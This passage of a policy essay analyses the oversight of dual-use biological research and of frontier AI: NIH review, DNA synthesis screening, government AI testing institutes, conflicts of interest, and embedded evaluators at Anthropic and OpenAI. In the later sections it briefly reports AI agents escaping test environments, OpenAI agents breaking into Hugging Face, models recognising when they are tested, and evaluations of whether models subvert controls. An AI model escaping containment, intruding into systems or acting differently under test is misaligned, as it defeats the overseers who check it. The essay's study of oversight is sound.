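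Ehrlich describes a robust debate, and the voting partly supports her, because a board that merely followed instructions would probably not have split 12 to 6 on one paper while agreeing on the other. But Osterholm complained about what members heard before they voted, and sincere members can reach a biased conclusion if the speakers were selected in a biased way. The practical reason is also awkward for the government, because its agencies asked for advice and then failed to provide the system that would have let the board keep to its first recommendation. There is no proof that they did so deliberately, but an agency can defeat a recommendation it dislikes by never making it workable.

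Secrecy made these charges harder to answer. The board met in private because the papers contained sensitive methods, and members had promised confidentiality. Ehrlich writes that when inaccurate accounts leaked, the board could not correct them and lost credibility.

### A funder that also regulates

The director of the institute that had paid for both studies took part in the March debate as a non-voting member. An agency that funds an experiment has already decided the work is worthwhile, and would look careless if someone else declared it too dangerous to publish. Ehrlich calls this an inherent conflict of interest. She proposed a presidential commission with its own staff and budget, which could call meetings and set the agenda itself. The agency that had funded a project would have only a limited role in discussing it.

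Smith and Kamradt-Scott also regard scientists as an interest group that prefers to regulate itself, but they would keep oversight tied to funding. A funder can ask for changes before an experiment begins, while a journal editor sees only the finished results. Scientists who depend on grants have a strong reason to comply. As a funder, NIH therefore had the best means of controlling risky research, but it also had an obvious reason to find little of it.

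Screening at NIH found little research of concern. A policy the government issued in March 2012 required agencies to look for projects that involved any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and might produce any of seven dangerous effects. Fewer than 800 of NIH's more than 50,000 projects involved a listed agent, and NIH classed ten as dual-use research of concern. Holtcamp describes two surveys by NIH investigators that gave similar results. In one, they flagged 2.9% of 3,444 progress reports as having any potential for misuse. In the other, they initially flagged 1.6% of 734 registrations with NIH's own biosafety committee as possibly of concern, but dropped all of those flags after closer review.

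These numbers suggest that careful oversight would not burden most biologists. They can't show that NIH found every dangerous project, because NIH staff made the judgements and the 2012 list was narrow. In an experiment published in 2001, Australian scientists made mousepox, a relative of smallpox, lethal to mice that normally resist it. Mousepox was not on the 2012 list, so an identical project could have passed without review.

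A series of accidents at American government laboratories in 2014, including a possible exposure of staff to live anthrax, prompted the White House to pause some federal research funding that October. The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. According to NIH's director, the pause stopped 21 projects, and NIH later found ways to fund ten of them.

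The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and gave the decision to a new committee in the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department. The committee would review research that scientists reasonably expected to create or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. It met in private, and the department did not name the committee's members. The public learned from the journal *Science* in February 2019 that the committee had approved further bird flu experiments by Kawaoka and Fouchier.

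In about five years, the committee reviewed only three projects. It depended on NIH to send it cases, so it had no say over projects that NIH did not refer. The GAO found in 2023 that the department had not explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant, although referrals depended on that phrase. The low number of reviews could mean that work requiring review was rare or that NIH interpreted the phrase narrowly. Outsiders could not tell which without a list of the projects NIH had considered but not referred.

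### The EcoHealth Alliance grants

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied how viruses pass from animals to people, received an NIH grant in 2014 for work on bat coronaviruses. It passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In 2016 NIH asked whether some of the planned experiments fell under the funding pause, and accepted EcoHealth's argument that they did not. But it required EcoHealth to stop and tell NIH if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. The Intercept later obtained correspondence showing that EcoHealth itself had suggested the wording of that requirement.

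In January 2023, the health department's inspector general reported on three of EcoHealth's NIH grants, worth about $8 million in total. The inspector general found that NIH had recognised the research's risks but did not monitor it effectively. EcoHealth submitted a progress report in August 2021 that was due in September 2019, and NIH took almost as long to ask for it. The progress report described mice that became sicker with an altered virus than with the original one, a result that NIH said EcoHealth should have reported immediately. NIH also could not get laboratory records from Wuhan. The inspector general questioned about $90,000 of EcoHealth's spending.

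EcoHealth replied that NIH's online system had blocked it from submitting the report on time, and that it had already described the relevant mouse work in 2018. It said the virus had not shown the sustained extra growth that would have triggered the condition. It also argued that the research was not gain-of-function work under the government's rules, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people. The department later said it had found no evidence of a fault in the system. It suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024 and barred the organisation and its former president, Peter Daszak, from federal funding for five years in January 2025.

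The inspector general also criticised NIH for ending the main grant in April 2020, days after President Trump had said he would stop it. NIH gave no valid reason and did not explain how EcoHealth could appeal. NIH thus failed to follow its own rules both when it was slow to check on EcoHealth and when it gave way to political pressure to end the grant.

None of this establishes where COVID-19 came from. The viruses in the experiments EcoHealth reported were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2 to have turned into it. The pandemic's origin remains unresolved, and the missing records from Wuhan leave investigators with less evidence. But the oversight failures don't depend on the answer, because NIH would have learned about a worrying result two years late even if the pandemic had never happened.

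### Committees that review their own colleagues

In the United States, institutions' own biosafety committees review most experiments, which never reach a national committee. NIH's guidelines require each biosafety committee to have at least five members, but only two of them must have no other connection to the institution.

These committees focus mainly on preventing accidents. Ron Atlas, a biologist who helped write the 2004 report on misuse, told Holtcamp that they "don't think about dual use, just biosafety". Journals added little scrutiny. Of the 155 that replied to a survey of 400, only 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use research.

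Institutions also have a reason to keep accidents quiet. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in a laboratory. The university did not tell federal authorities until the following year, after a small campaign group, the Sunshine Project, had requested its records. The government already had the power to punish the university, but it acted only after that request. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suspended the university's work with the most dangerous pathogens, and the university paid a $1 million fine.

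Local approval can leave it unclear whether researchers also needed approval from another body. In 2022 scientists at Boston University combined parts of two strains of the COVID-19 virus and tested the result on mice. NIH rebuked the university for not seeking its permission, although the new strain was less lethal than the original, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022). The university answered that its own biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work, and that NIH had not directly paid for the experiments. If a university can avoid federal review by paying for the riskiest part of a project from another account, review depends more on how the work is funded than on how dangerous it is.

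NIH has begun to open the committees to public scrutiny. Since June 2025 it has published their membership and expected institutions to post their meeting minutes (Harvard Medical School, *Immediate*). In August 2026 it proposed to replace its recombinant DNA guidelines, which are nearly 50 years old, with a policy that also covers unmodified organisms that cause human disease. Under the draft (NIH, 2026), institutions would have to post every incident report online. But a single committee member could approve certain low-risk experiments, and institutions would no longer report minor incidents to NIH. NIH was still considering the draft in November 2026.

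Publishing incident reports would let anyone do what the Sunshine Project did, but without having to wait for records. It could also make laboratory staff more reluctant to report mistakes. Because the number of reported incidents depends partly on staff's willingness to report them, a rise would not necessarily mean that laboratories had become less safe.

A scientist who is willing to lie can evade a conscientious committee. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had presented an ethics approval from a hospital in Shenzhen, but the hospital said that its committee had never met to discuss the project and that it suspected the signatures were forged. Investigators and later a court in Shenzhen found that he had used forged ethics documents, and the court sentenced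 him to three years in prison in December 2019.

He Jiankui evaded oversight rather than capturing it. A clinic could have exposed the forgery by asking the committee whether it had approved the project. Several American scientists had also heard about He's plans beforehand. Some advised him against them, but none is known to have alerted the Chinese authorities. Scientists may have no habit of reporting experiments they disapprove of.

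### American rules since 2024

In May 2024 the White House issued new rules that brought dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens under one policy and required special review of more experiments. The rules were narrower than a proposal that had alarmed many scientists the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter control, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with The New York Times (Zimmer and Mueller 2024). He thought it was much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the government would still tell the public little about the research it reviewed.

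The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy. NIH then withdrew its instructions for applying the 2024 policy and stopped accepting grant applications for research covered by the order, according to its *Implementation Update*. Funding agencies suspended 40 existing projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

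The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than a year later, dated 20 July, and drops the list of pathogens. It bans federal funding for research on any biological agent if the research has a substantial risk of producing one of seven effects, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and could seriously harm society. If a project only might produce such an effect, a new national body must review it before an agency can fund it.

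The policy calls this body an "independent third-party review body", but the agencies that fund the research set it up. Its members must have no conflicts of interest. It makes a recommendation, and the funder makes the final decision. The president's office has to clear every agency's plan for applying the policy. Unlike Ehrlich's proposed commission, the body is not guaranteed its own staff or budget. It may be independent in practice, but under the policy that depends on its members.

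The new body does have one important advantage over the committee of 2017, because a funder could no longer hide a project from it simply by not referring it. Scientists must state in writing whether their research could fall under the policy, and funding agencies must pass the relevant statements to the body even when the answer is no. The body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. It must also publish an annual report on its recommendations.

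The rules give scientists whose work is near the boundary reason to be cautious. If they declare a project, they must write a risk assessment and wait for a review, which has a 90-day target. Failing to recognise and report banned research can cost up to five years of federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told Huxiu's source that the policy was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. Lipsitch was less hostile, saying in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the policy could be anything from too permissive to too restrictive, depending on how officials applied it. The American Society for Microbiology speaks for microbiologists, many of whom depend on federal grants. It warned that shutting down such broadly defined research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks (ASM, 2026).

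The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days, until mid-November, to issue guidance. In the second half of November, Harvard Medical School was still telling its researchers to watch for NIH's guidance. The projects that NIH had flagged remained on hold, although case-by-case review was supposed to replace the suspension.

The policy does not cover laboratories that take no federal money and only encourages them to adopt similar procedures. Universities with federal grants must report potentially dangerous work funded by others, which closes part of the gap that the Boston University case exposed. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require a new law.

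### Companies that screen DNA orders

Many biologists can now send a gene's sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post instead of extracting it from an organism. In 2002 researchers built poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which showed that a dangerous virus could be ordered in pieces. Private groups responded before the government did. By the mid-2000s they had developed software for companies to check orders voluntarily, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2009 leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening procedure, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

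A DNA supplier that screens orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA. It keeps a record and may alert the authorities. Screening costs money and sometimes delays or prevents a sale, while a competitor that skips it can charge less. A buyer with bad intentions can also look for the supplier that checks least. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 shipped the fragments.

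In 2024 the government told scientists with federal life-science grants to buy only from suppliers that followed a screening framework. Suppliers vouched for their own compliance. The May 2025 order called for a revision within 90 days, but the White House did not issue one until 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main change as a move from self-attestation to testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will verify screening software and try to trick the software and the suppliers. To sell to federal grantees, suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, and keep records for eight years. Laboratory machines that print DNA must generally run only jobs that verified software has approved.

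Grantees have until 13 July 2027 to switch to certified DNA suppliers and until 11 October 2027 for the machines. The policy does not bind private buyers or the companies that serve only them. It is also easy to undo. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) had already warned of "policy whiplash" between administrations unless Congress wrote the rules into law.

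Some of the industry also wants screening to be compulsory. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, leaders of American DNA manufacturers, scientists and security experts signed an open letter asking Congress to require it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would cover all suppliers that sell to American customers and subject them to audits.

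Stigler's theory of capture partly fits this case, because DNA companies that already pay for screening would benefit from a law that imposed the same cost on cheaper rivals. But their interest largely matches the public's, because screening protects people only if a dangerous buyer can't buy from a company that doesn't screen. The content of the rules would be a better test of capture than the companies' support for them. Congress might worry, for instance, if a bill required one company's software or set fees that only large suppliers could afford.

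### Australia's separate regulator

International bodies have little power over any of this. Zhang (2026) notes in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* that the World Health Organization's 2022 guidance is voluntary and that the Biological Weapons Convention has no means of verifying compliance. Countries have had to choose their own arrangements, and Australia's differ usefully from the American ones.

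Since 2001, Australian law has required anyone working with genetically modified organisms to follow the same national rules, whether the work is publicly or privately funded. A statutory official, the Gene Technology Regulator, licenses the riskier experiments. The regulator does not fund research, so it is not judging work it has paid for, and ministers cannot tell it whether to grant a particular licence. Local biosafety committees still assess much of the lower-risk work.

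The regulator's job is to protect health and the environment from the organisms themselves, so preventing the misuse of published knowledge falls largely to others. When Smith and Kamradt-Scott compared Australia and the United States in 2014, Australia's main medical research funder was planning to leave dual-use questions to scientists and their institutions under a code of conduct. They thought this would be burdensome, hard to enforce and too reliant on trust, and recommended an American-style advisory board and federal review of funded projects. Australia relied on scientists to police misuse, although it had an independent regulator for accidents. The United States had a national board to consider misuse but no general law for privately funded laboratories.

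Nobody has shown that Australia's system makes laboratories safer. Serious accidents are rare and Australia does much less of this research, so a clean record could easily be luck. A better comparison would count how often reviewers of similar experiments in both countries asked for changes, and how often the scientists made them.

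## Government bodies that oversee AI

Most government bodies that test AI models need the developer's permission to start, and they cannot refuse a licence as Australia's gene technology regulator can. Britain and the United States announced institutes of this kind in November 2023. The American institute has since changed its name twice and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The EU's AI Office is a regulator with legal powers that neither institute has.

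| | US testing institute | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | European Commission |
| Power over developers | None of its own | None of its own | Can demand information, evaluate and restrict models, and fine providers |
| Budget | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
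| Who chooses and removes its head | The administration | Ministers or officials | The Commission |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | Compulsory, with fines for refusal |
| Conflict rules for outside experts | A criminal statute, if they become government employees | Government rules on declaring interests | Panel members must be independent of AI providers and publish their interests |

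ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American institute's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts half of a two-year government loan in the American figure, and still finds that the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill to write the American institute into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed an amendment to make it $100 million, but withdrew it.

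The British institute also seems to have more influence. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on its GPT-5.6 model and Anthropic's report on its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American one. This is weak evidence about the quality of the American tests, since the American institute may have reported flaws privately. The British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. These ties help the institute be heard within government, but they also make it harder for staff to publish something the government would dislike.

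The EU's AI Office can act without a developer's consent, but its power to fine companies gives it no leverage over a foreign government, as the American export ban on Mythos showed.

The AI Act also gives the office a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, chosen by the Commission. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office a formal alert, and the office then decides whether to investigate. The experts must be independent of AI providers and publish a declaration of interests. A researcher whose laboratory relies on a donor with shares in a developer might still qualify, so the panel's independence depends largely on what the declarations cover and who reads them.

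### Directors removed and reports withheld

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge of the American institute. Transformer reports that this was partly because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. A government could reasonably worry about a former Anthropic employee running the body that tests the company's models, but officials presumably knew where he had worked when they hired him, and they could have kept him away from those tests.

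His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman who wrote to the commerce secretary in August, describes the departure as a resignation in one passage and cites reports of an ouster in another. The head of the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over temporarily, and the institute still had no permanent director in November.

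In June, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told the institute to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the administration to let the institute publish where possible, arguing that outside researchers and AI companies benefited from its work. ABC News's statement that the institute has stopped publishing its research is too broad, because NIST still lists new guidance from it, including a draft open for comment until February 2027, and assessments of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. But all the 2026 assessments it lists are of Chinese models. Khanna complains that these no longer cover propaganda and censorship, although Trump's AI plan told the institute to study both.

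Government bodies have legitimate reasons to publish less about American models. Developers share them in confidence, and a detailed report on a weakness could help an attacker. But publishing less also benefits American developers, because the public reads about their competitors' flaws and not theirs.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office.

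Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Others think the move could bring the institute more attention and money. No one has shown that the White House changed a finding, but an informal reporting line would make such a change hard to detect, because staff might soften a finding before anyone wrote it down.

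### Voluntary tests with secret criteria

In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, Trump asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss risks if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria cover too few models or the review is too short.

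The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones the scheme covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets and applies the standard, and that no outsider is in a position to catch errors. It suggests involving federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money. But these centres do depend on money from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would find it harder to contradict the agency than to resist a company.

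The administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. Without seeing it, outsiders can't check whether officials treat similar models alike.

The government has also forced Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, which the Congressional Research Service suggests could affect how willingly companies cooperate in future. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, but the decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including the White House chief of staff, the treasury secretary, several business leaders and David Sacks, who had by then left his post as Trump's AI adviser. The testing institute appears to have examined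 the model days earlier, with little effect on the decision.

### David Sacks and his waivers

Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. He served as a special government employee, a part-time status for people who expect to work no more than 130 days in a year. This let him stay at his investment firm, Craft Ventures, but the main criminal conflict-of-interest law still applied to him.

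Section 208 of the federal criminal code forbids officials to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter that would affect their finances or those of a spouse, minor child, business partner or outside employer. A particular matter can be one company's contract or a rule for a single industry, but not a policy for the economy as a whole. An offender faces up to a year in prison, or up to five years for a wilful breach.

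An official with a conflict can sell the investment, stand aside or get a waiver. To grant a waiver, whoever appointed the official must state in writing, after full disclosure, that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. Federal ethics rules let the appointer weigh the size of the interest against the official's total wealth. A $10 million stake could therefore be too large to waive for a civil servant but look minor for a billionaire, even though both would profit equally from a favourable policy.

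The White House gave Sacks a waiver for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and another for AI in June. He had sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. But he and Craft Ventures kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report carried by Michigan Public.

Kathleen Clark, a law professor who studies government ethics, told NPR that these were "sham ethics waivers" without rigorous analysis. She compared them to a presidential pardon in advance, because they meant the government wouldn't prosecute Sacks for conduct the statute would ordinarily forbid. Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the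 waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. The White House said that he had dealt with any potential conflicts and that his knowledge of the industry was valuable.

Sacks may have given up large profits by selling some investments and still have stood to gain from those he kept, so both sides can be right about the money. His argument that he had no conflict is weaker, because an official needs a waiver only for an interest that would otherwise keep him out of a decision. The difficulty of selling shares in private start-ups quickly is a fair reason not to require an adviser to sell everything, but a less convincing reason to let him work on policy for the whole AI industry.

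The filings show that Sacks had a financial stake, and there is good evidence that he influenced policy. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered onerous, an idea Sacks had pushed several times before it succeeded. But OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the same measure. Nobody has shown that Sacks's investments changed his advice. He might have opposed state regulation just as strongly without them, since many technology investors share that view. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and a leading opponent of Sacks's policies, told NPR that Sacks's judgement bothered him more than his conflicts of interest.

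Researchers could detect favouritism among patent examiners because each examiner had made many decisions about many firms. Sacks advised on a handful of large policies, and no comparable adviser without investments worked on them. Conflict-of-interest rules exist for cases like this, but a broad waiver leaves the public to rely on the adviser's good faith.

Sacks left the post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers. In May, Trump rejected a draft of what became Executive Order 14409 hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), describes the version Trump signed in June as scaled back. If the report about Sacks is accurate, his influence depended more on his access to the president than on the job that had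 required the waivers.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force, led by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal work on AI. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) also lists Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael and federal personnel office head Scott Kupor as members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

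Trump's Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority and no budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can't order a company to do anything or fund its own tests. Its members have considerable power in their own jobs, so the force could still matter a great deal if they agree on what to do. But without a statute, Congress and the courts have no legal mandate against which to judge its work. Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies, but no law requires it to hear from any of them.

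Ferguson's position is the most awkward. His agency is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, over AI agents that escaped their test environments. He also attended the September meeting at which leading developers signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump. As a member of the task force, he must now help the government work with companies that he may have to take to court. This could influence him even if he owns no shares in them, since a president who wants good relations with the companies could tell him so.

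Kupor was managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz before he joined the government. The firm invests heavily in AI and, according to election spending records, backs a campaign against state AI laws. A former job is a different kind of tie from a current shareholding, and the more likely danger is cultural capture.

Senior officials must disclose their investments and report most sales of shares, usually within 45 days. The forms give values in wide bands, such as $5 million to $25 million, so they can show that an official held a stake but not exactly how much it was worth. They reveal even less about why an official sold. Officials often sell because an ethics agreement requires it, so a large sale may mean that the rules worked. To judge whether a stake mattered, an investigator would need to compare the dates of ownership with the decisions the official took part in, but the task force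 has no duty to publish minutes.

### Funding ties on the UN's AI panel

An expert can also have a conflict through a grant, if the donor has invested in the companies the expert assesses. This became an issue in 2026 for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members advise governments and have no regulatory power. The panel first met in March and published a preliminary report in July. Its rules require members to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), governments want advice that takes account of politics, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, and such a body has to balance the two.

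On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. This acknowledgement is not an admission of bias, and the direction of any bias is hard to predict. A donor with a stake in a developer would profit from a report that reassured governments, but some early donors to AI companies also funded research on the dangers of AI because they feared the technology.

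Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the UN panel's report for defining AI in a way that leaves out the people who design and train the systems, which could help developers avoid blame. But Salvaggio traces the wording to earlier definitions from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and the EU's AI Act, and finds the same shift in many policy documents since 2019, so the panel could have adopted it without any encouragement from donors. The report also attributes harm chiefly to "design and deployment decisions", which would be odd if it aimed to protect the companies that make those decisions.

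The known ties justify a closer look at who drafted which passages. If members with ties to the donors repeatedly softened criticism of the two companies over other members' objections, the drafts should show it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Politicians can also turn public power against a company they dislike. The most disputed American example began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers whose products could let someone sabotage or spy on military systems, and it shuts a company out of defence work.

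The government argues that a military can't depend on software whose maker might change or limit it. A company that objects to a mission could, in theory, alter a model that soldiers rely on. The government also argues that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool, without a veto from a private company. Anthropic's supporters answer that the Pentagon could have bought from another company but instead used a security label to punish Anthropic for stating its terms in public.

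Courts have ruled in opposite ways on two parallel designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

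Officials can have a genuine security concern and also want to punish a company, so neither ruling settles why they acted. Their treatment of other suppliers would be better evidence. Any company that runs a model on its own servers can alter it, so the government's argument also applies to Anthropic's competitors. The security explanation would be more convincing if officials required technical safeguards from all of these companies and designated only the one that refused. Retaliation would be the better explanation if they let competitors keep the same control without safeguards.

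The removal of Burns and the controls on Mythos and Fable also went against Anthropic or people connected with it, and several such decisions are more suspicious than one. But the administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and Mythos had hacking abilities that would have worried any government. Officials within the administration also disagreed, since Transformer reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access to its models.

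The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer in this dispute, not its regulator, but it could label a supplier a security risk, which few customers can do. Other developers now have reason to hesitate before refusing government requests. That could make them more willing to let officials test their models, but also less likely to object when asked for something improper.

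## Evaluators invited in by AI companies

A private evaluator has even less power over an AI company than a government testing institute, because the company can turn it away without offending a government. Until 2026 most outside evaluators tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons such tests miss important risks. A company's staff may use a dangerous model long before its release. The risk also depends on how the company monitors its models, which an outsider can't learn by testing a model. And models sometimes recognise a test, which makes the results harder to trust.

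Apollo studies whether AI models deceive the people who run them. It was already trying to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, but recent events supported the argument. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then made a similar promise. The two companies have since given evaluators access on very different terms.

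### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. Six METR employees have company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

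Anthropic gave up some control by agreeing to new terms for METR's reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the older terms, under which Anthropic could redact any part of METR's review or stop its publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But evaluators who know that a company can redact or block their report may write it more cautiously.

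METR published its first large report from inside Anthropic on 5 November. Its staff had interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

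Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. These rights are valuable because they at least let readers know what is missing. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

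### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a separate task.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports |
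| METR | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Samples of the model at different stages, and records of its training and tests | Its own findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected tests | A report covering only released models |
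| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Researchers work alongside OpenAI's staff | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay protects the public when a report describes a weakness that an attacker could use, but a long delay could also postpone bad news until after a product launch.

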